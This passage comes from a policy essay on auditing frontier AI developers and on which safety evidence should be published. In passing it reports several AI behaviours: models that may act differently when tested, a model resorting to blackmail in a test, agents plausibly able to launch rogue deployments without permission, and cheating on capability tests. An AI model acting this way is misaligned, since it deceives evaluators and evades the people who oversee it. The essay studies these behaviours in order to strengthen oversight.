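|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party with suitable experience | Developer picks and presumably pays | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations the state designates; auditors on its register | Apparently the developer, if it wants an assessment | Probably what the contract allows | Probably what the contract allows |
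| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | Developer picks and may pay | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | An organisation with a federal licence | Developer picks and presumably pays | Unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

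Federal and state officials could challenge a redaction in a verification report as too broad, and the Department of Commerce would have 30 days to review it. California's SB 53 has no comparable check on redactions.

The bill gives much stronger protection to the verification organisations themselves. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue them only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take the job. If an organisation earned $1 million from an assessment and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $1 billion, its expected liability would equal its whole fee. But the bill protects any organisation that held a licence at the time of the assessment, whereas Brundage and colleagues proposed protecting only auditors who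 follow established best practices.

The main penalty for bad work would therefore be losing the licence. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke it if the organisation's methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified fell short and it had not both identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would reward organisations for finding faults, but also for listing every conceivable weakness, which would make a serious warning harder to spot.

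The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees in July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

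If it passes, developers may not need two audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois has a process for accepting equivalent or stricter federal rules in place of its own.

### Accountants and bank examiners

People who favour AI audits often point to accountants, who routinely see secrets valuable to competitors and publish an opinion without revealing them. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors can also borrow accountants' distinction between error and fraud, and their practice of checking a company's internal controls as well as its figures.

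Accountants can ask a bank whether an account really contains the money, but AI auditors can't consult an independent record of how dangerous a model is, because no outside party holds one. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

Even with that advantage, auditors paid by their clients have failed badly. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after Arthur Andersen had approved accounts that hid its debts. Andersen also sold consulting services to Enron. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when it emerged that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues think both cases show the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

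AI auditing could easily create the same danger, because there are so few frontier developers. A specialist firm with four clients paying $1 million each would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a bad report. A large accounting or consulting firm could absorb the loss, but it might have other business with the developer that it wanted to protect, as Andersen did. A ban on financial interests clearly covers owning shares but may not cover a consulting contract.

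Having the developer pay is less of a problem if someone else chooses the auditor. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and assign auditors for fixed terms. New York already plans to charge large developers for part of the cost of handling their disclosures. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source only at AAL-3 and above, though they want alternatives to developer payment explored urgently. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both leave the choice of auditor to the company.

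Bank examiners avoid this problem because they work for public authorities. Anthropic compared METR's role to theirs, and the comparison is right about the daily work, since people who stay inside a company learn what normal looks like and can notice when something changes. But unlike bank examiners, METR can't stay without the company's consent or order it to fix the problems it finds in its safeguards.

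American examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential, whereas METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Examiners' authority also doesn't guarantee that banks fix their problems. They had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not get them fixed in time.

### Accreditation before the science settles

Accreditation is formal recognition by a public or standards body that an auditor is competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

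The best argument against licensing auditors now is that nobody knows which methods deserve approval. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Two accredited auditors could pick different rules, follow them faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The FRONTIER Act calls for an even harder judgment, because it defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licence would make such a judgment look more scientific than it is, and might make customers less careful. Licensing could also entrench today's methods, since a licensed organisation would have to justify departing from the plan the government approved.

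It would also take a long time to learn from experience which auditors are good. As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year with good auditors and a 3% chance with bad ones. Over ten years, the chance that none of them has a catastrophe is about 60% with good auditors (0.99^50) and 22% with bad ones (0.97^50). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only mild evidence that the auditors were good.

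Supporters of accreditation answer that much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on measuring catastrophic risk. An auditor can establish whether a monitor was running, whether the company tested a model by its own deadline, and what staff did after an alarm. These were the weak points in the incidents of 2026. A public body can also check that auditors are independent, protect secrets and employ people who understand the technology. It could test their skill by giving them a practice case with planted faults and counting how many they find, which would take weeks instead of decades.

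Illinois will require audits in 2028 whether or not the methods are ready, so delaying accreditation would leave each company to decide for itself which auditors are competent. Accountants also had to start auditing before all their standards were settled, and they still rely heavily on professional judgment.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of opinion. Accreditation looks workable now for auditors who judge whether a company kept its promises and had its controls on, but premature for those who judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unless they also state how much evidence they had and what they assumed. The FRONTIER Act would license organisations to give the second kind of opinion and would allow 180 days to write the rules. It allows for nobody qualifying, because the duty to hire a verification organisation would begin only a year after the government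 had licensed one that could take on a client.

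## What should be public and what should stay confidential

An auditor's signed opinion can assure the public that a company kept its promises, but readers don't see the evidence, and sometimes they should. A company can publish the number of tests behind a safety claim without harming anyone, even if the same file contains a prompt that got past the filter and could help someone make a weapon if published.

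Developers have five main reasons for keeping information private: publishing it might help attackers, help competitors, make the model easier to steal, spoil a test, or discourage companies from looking for problems. Each reason justifies withholding some information, but is only an excuse for withholding the rest.

### Attackers, competitors and thieves

The most serious reason for confidentiality is that publishing details could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out preliminary thinking on biological tests from the companies in the main industry body for AI developers, describes information hazards, where a published fact helps someone do harm, and attention hazards, where publicity leads attackers to an idea they had overlooked. These hazards are a strong reason to withhold working prompts, unfixed weaknesses and detailed accounts of how an attack might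 go. They don't justify withholding the number of prompts, the share that got through or the name of whoever ran the test, because an attacker who learns that 1% of dangerous requests got through still doesn't know which requests those were.

A very high failure rate is a harder case, because attackers can use the number alone to choose which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to name a vulnerable model if it is already public, so that outside security experts can help. Elsewhere, it advises them not to reveal which model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A company selling such a model can avoid the dilemma by fixing the filter or withdrawing the model.

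The risk of helping competitors is a good reason to withhold a model's architecture, its training methods and the data that made it better at a task, but a poor reason to withhold test results. Kolt and colleagues show how a company could write an incident report that describes the dangerous use but leaves out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

A company can disclose some safety-relevant facts about a secret design without disclosing the design itself. For its assessment in early 2026, METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models had architectures that let them think in something other than readable English. All four said no, according to an essay by a METR staff member on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But such answers go out of date, as The Information's September report on Astra's less visible thinking suggests.

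The risk of theft justifies secrecy about security arrangements. Kolt and colleagues would have a company tell only governments the location of the data centres it uses for training and which known flaws remain in its software. But a company can safely say whether and when outsiders have tested its security, and whether it has fixed any problems they found.

The risk of theft is also a reason to share a confidential document with few organisations, since each recipient is another place to steal it from. If ten organisations hold a document and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 show that careful evaluators are targets too.

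### Tests that publication spoils

Publishing a test can also make it less useful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that the more test prompts are public, the harder it is to establish that developers didn't train their models on them. A high score might then show only that the model had been trained on the test.

This justifies keeping most of a private test confidential, but not hiding the number of questions, the scoring method or every example. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. None of the three reports from 2025 that Reed and colleagues scored included one, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the forum.

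This reason for keeping test questions confidential also weakens with time. Once a company retires a test because its models score too high, publishing the questions does little harm to future testing, though some questions may still be too dangerous to release.

### Teaching companies not to look

A bad test result can help a company fix its model, but a company that must publish the result may prefer not to run the test. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* describes this as a company "burying its head in the sand", and adds that staff might share less evidence of risk even with each other if an embedded outsider could put it in a public report.

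In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test, and alarming headlines followed. A competitor that had never run such a test would have had nothing to disclose. Fortune (2025) commented that fear-mongering headlines were not very useful, but that hiding problems found before release would create mistrust and slow the adoption of AI.

The worry that disclosure will discourage candor and testing is a strong reason to keep employees' frank reports of near misses confidential, and perhaps early exploratory tests too. It doesn't justify withholding a test that a company cites in support of a public claim, because the company chose to make that claim.

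Companies also have the strongest incentive to avoid looking for risks when they must disclose whatever they find but have no duty to look. California's requirement to summarise "any assessment" of internal risks may have this weakness. A rule could require certain tests, or require a company that skipped one to say so publicly, which would make skipping a test embarrassing as well.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest legally protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting, and having companies make a deposit that they get back gradually if they report in good faith. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured some legal protection too. Such protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for a danger just by reporting it. Kolt and colleagues would also remove the developer's name from damaging reports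 before other companies and experts see them, but they concede that readers may often guess the name from the tests because there are so few frontier developers.

Secrecy doesn't ensure that companies act on what they find, either. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

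### What publicity adds

The best argument for publishing safety work is that outsiders find mistakes in it. The makers of a virology test showed that OpenAI's easier version of the test had obscured the progress between o1 and o3. They could do this only because OpenAI had published its scores and test format. Reed and colleagues note that several companies already share details of their tests with selected bodies such as government institutes, but fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

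Evaluators can miss considerations when only a few of them can discuss the evidence. While METR waited for companies to finish their redactions to its 2026 assessment, only a tiny group there could see and discuss all the material for months. When they could finally talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up, according to Planned Obsolescence. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, the group was a single employee, who spent three weeks hiding what he knew in meetings with his own manager.

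The assessors also had to know in advance what to ask. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment, so they couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of the essay's author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

Public reports also let developers copy one another's good practices. Developers could share some of these privately, but the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose excludes companies that don't contribute information, and a careless developer that refuses to join may be the one that most needs to learn from the others. That company can still read a public report, as can new developers and university researchers.

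Voters and customers need less detail, but they do need to know what a model can do, how well its protections work and how sure the company is. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this evidence can prevent too much caution as well as too little, so developers with good safeguards also stand to gain. Timing matters as much as detail. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Transformer that companies should disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, to give the public more time to prepare.

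The last benefit is that the public can check on those who oversee companies confidentially. From the outside, a regulator that receives an alarming report and does nothing looks the same as one that receives no alarming reports. To let outsiders see whether anyone is reading the reports, a regulator could publish the date and type of each filing and whether it asked any questions, without revealing what the company wrote.

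Publishing more pages is not always better. A commenter on Transformer's article complained that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked for practical ways to share test results safely.

### Who would see what

Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme that would supplement what companies already publish. In the paper's appendix on biology, only governments would get the list of biology papers and data used in training. Governments, other developers and experts would all learn whether the model could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen, how the company tested this, and how it tries to stop attackers. The scheme therefore protects commercial secrets more strictly than it protects some dangerous information.

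The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological information mainly by how dangerous it is. It would generally publish the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Detailed threat scenarios and methods would go to trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets would stay with the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies.

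Individual companies have also said what they intend to publish. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to cover the scope of its testing, the results for each kind of danger it tracks, and its reasons for deploying a model, and Anthropic's promise to publish "key information" without sensitive details. Readers can more easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because Anthropic decides what is key and what is sensitive.

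The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, would go much further. Its Plan A proposes "total research transparency" as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Anyone could see roughly what a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would remain secret.

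| Information | Kolt and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Total research transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test results | Governments, participating developers and experts | Usually the public | The public |
| Detailed test methods | Governments, participating developers and experts | Trusted networks; the public if the test itself is public | The public |
| A specific unfixed weakness | Governments, and in many cases participating developers and experts | Developer, evaluator and perhaps security agencies | The public, unless it falls under the exception for sensitive information |
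| Training data | Governments | Developer and perhaps government agencies | Mostly the public |

The METR staff member who wrote about Plan A would like to see it happen, but acknowledges that it would nearly wipe out some extremely valuable intellectual property and eliminate much of the United States' lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system based on outside auditing. In March 2025, METR itself made the more modest suggestion that the US government prepare to require reports on training runs and deployments above a certain size if circumstances warranted it.

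Other proposals fall between these. Charnock and colleagues use tiers for internal models, and note that companies may withhold stress-test results only because the results look bad. The workshop participants would share general findings widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model, such as the chain of events it considers, could often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

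### Who has to make the case

The proposals differ most on how to handle information when it is unclear whether it is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum would share it more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. Supporters of total transparency would publish it unless it falls under a short list of exceptions.

Suppose that, of 100 pieces of information about a model's biological tests, 50 are plainly harmless, 10 are plainly dangerous and 40 are uncertain. The public would see 50 under the forum's rule, and 90 if everything were public until someone showed that it was dangerous. The two sides disagree only about the 40 uncertain pieces.

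Companies seemed to accept a presumption of openness in their 2024 Seoul commitments, which Belfield (2025) quotes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* A company that withholds something because publishing it would increase risk should presumably be able to explain the risk. In practice, evaluators have often had to make the case for publishing instead. According to Planned Obsolescence, they have to justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment.

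The burden of proof should probably depend on the kind of information. Nobody can take back published instructions for getting past a biological filter, so people who want such details published should have to make the case. If a company publishes how many tests it ran, or on which days its filter was off, the worst likely result is embarrassment, so the company should have to explain why it withholds such facts.

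People also disagree about who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Redwood Research wants companies to publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides, and thinks that staff who write a safety case would feel pressure to argue that the model is safe. One objection is that a company could barely look for evidence and then report that it had found no compelling sign of danger. Redwood Research agrees that developers should have to show that their models are safe, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

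Companies have more reason to publish safety evidence when they have to prove that a model is safe, because missing evidence then counts against them. If critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, each omission makes their job harder.

Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum expect more openness when a company claims that a model *can't* do something, since there should be less dangerous information to reveal. By that standard, Anthropic could have said more about why Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapons. But Anthropic had judged the model capable of helping with known weapons, so an attacker might have used a precise list of its weaknesses to work out which human expert to look for.

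### Verdicts without the evidence

When evidence has to stay private, a trusted reviewer can read it and publish a verdict. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive details of biological tests, as do Reed and colleagues. McCaslin and colleagues also want the company to include the verdict in its public report.

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have made these deployments very hard to stop. From this verdict, the public learned something important that it could not have established from system cards, and no company had to publish the details of its monitoring.

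METR also disclosed the compromises behind the report. It didn't need the companies' approval to publish, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to the use of its private information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned these changes only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but readers can't tell how much harsher the report would have been without them.

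An evaluator's verdict is a good substitute for evidence when competent people who saw the evidence would agree. If an evaluator confirms that a company sent 1,000 prompts, or that the filter was on, most readers need nothing more. A verdict is a worse substitute when the answer depends on judgment. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If METR had published only one estimate, readers would have missed the main finding, that the test couldn't settle what the time horizon was.

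Having more than one reviewer would help with questions like this. Redwood Research suggests letting several groups with different views read a mostly unredacted report. Groups could qualify by putting down a large deposit, collecting signatures or being appointed by a government. Their members might also promise to take no money from AI companies for the next five years. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, three independent reviewers would all miss it less than 3% of the time. But reviewers who read the same incomplete file are not very independent and would probably make many of the same mistakes.

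A public statement about a review can also give so little detail that it is nearly useless. The options listed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* range from saying nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months, in which evaluators would include any recommendations the company hadn't yet addressed. The company would then publish a plan for addressing them. Readers who couldn't see the evidence could at least check whether the company had done what the evaluators asked.

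Supporters of total transparency doubt that even a very good verdict is enough. The Planned Obsolescence essay, whose author tests AI companies' claims for a living, says that auditing can achieve a lot but that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust. Kolt and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum are more willing to rely on a small group of trusted readers. The two sides disagree partly about how often such readers make mistakes that a larger group would catch, and there is very little evidence on that yet.

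### Publishing later

Some information is dangerous only for a while. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that details of a specific weakness could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. Computer security experts have long handled software flaws in a similar way.

Delaying publication works well for a flaw in one company's filter and for the questions in a retired test. It can also work for commercial secrets, which lose value as competitors catch up. It doesn't work for a new route to a biological weapon, which could be just as dangerous in 12 months. A trick that gets past one company's filter may also work on another's, so the first company should warn other developers before it publishes.

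A long delay also makes disclosure less useful. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so readers who waited 12 months for evidence about one model might by then be using a much later one. They could still learn whether the company had been honest, but too late to avoid the model. It would therefore help if companies disclosed fairly soon that a flaw had existed and how serious it was, and kept the method of exploiting it private for longer.

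A promise to publish later is also easy to forget or revise. When a company decides to release a model, it could give an evaluator a sealed copy of the document and a publication date. That would make it hard to rewrite the document after something went wrong.

### The biological claim, item by item

The table below applies these arguments to the claim "our safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons". It is an original analysis, and none of the groups discussed here has proposed this exact division.

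| Item | Public | Evaluator | Government | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | At release: the wording, and which models and products it covers. A prompt correction if it stops being true | At least 20 business days before release: access to the filter on every product | At release: also any uses without the filter, including internal ones | Customers rely on the claim, and attackers can find gaps in public products by trying them |
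| Test size and failure rate | At release: the number of prompts, attempts and failures | Before release: transcripts, and results for each kind of request | At release: the totals. On request: the detailed results | Totals don't show attackers which requests work, but detailed results might |
| Test questions | At release: one example without hazardous details. Later: harmless questions from retired tests | Before release: the full set, on secure computers | Before release: the full set, for specialist testers only | Publication spoils tests, and some questions are dangerous in themselves |
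| A known weakness | After the fix, or after 90 days: that it existed, how serious it was and how long it lasted. The method later, or never | At once: everything, so that the evaluator can test the fix | At once, if serious: everything, to a body with biological expertise | The method helps attackers, but the public should be able to judge how the company responded |
| The decision record | At release: who decided, when and why, what result would have stopped the release, and any major disagreement | During the review: the full record, except legal advice | On request: the full record. Automatically if the model has crossed a danger threshold | Most of it is embarrassing at worst, though staff may speak less freely if they expect full publication |

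The 90-day limit is the most debatable entry. If the company hasn't fixed the flaw by then, disclosing it could attract attackers. But without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. An evaluator could be allowed to grant a short extension and announce it without describing the flaw.

The STREAM checklist already includes much of the public part of the decision record. Under it, a company reports what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long it had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about the results, none of which helps anyone make a weapon.

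In a hypothetical test, a company sends its filter 1,000 dangerous requests, and 10 get through. It publishes both numbers, so readers can judge how precise the 1% failure rate is. The evaluator sees the individual results and notices that 10 of the 1,000 requests used the same disguise. The filter missed 7 of those 10, but only 3 of the other 990.

The published failure rate of 1% is accurate, but an attacker who discovers the disguise might get past the filter about 70% of the time. The company can't safely publish the disguise, but the evaluator can say on the day of release that the published rate greatly understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Government specialists receive the details immediately, and other developers get enough information to check their own filters.

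Three weeks later the company fixes the flaw and tells the public that it existed. The decision record is then the most interesting item. It may show that managers knew about the disguise and released the model anyway, in which case readers will want to know why. If it instead shows that nobody at the company had looked at the 10 failures individually, readers will learn something about how the company tests its models that they could not have learned from the failure rate alone.
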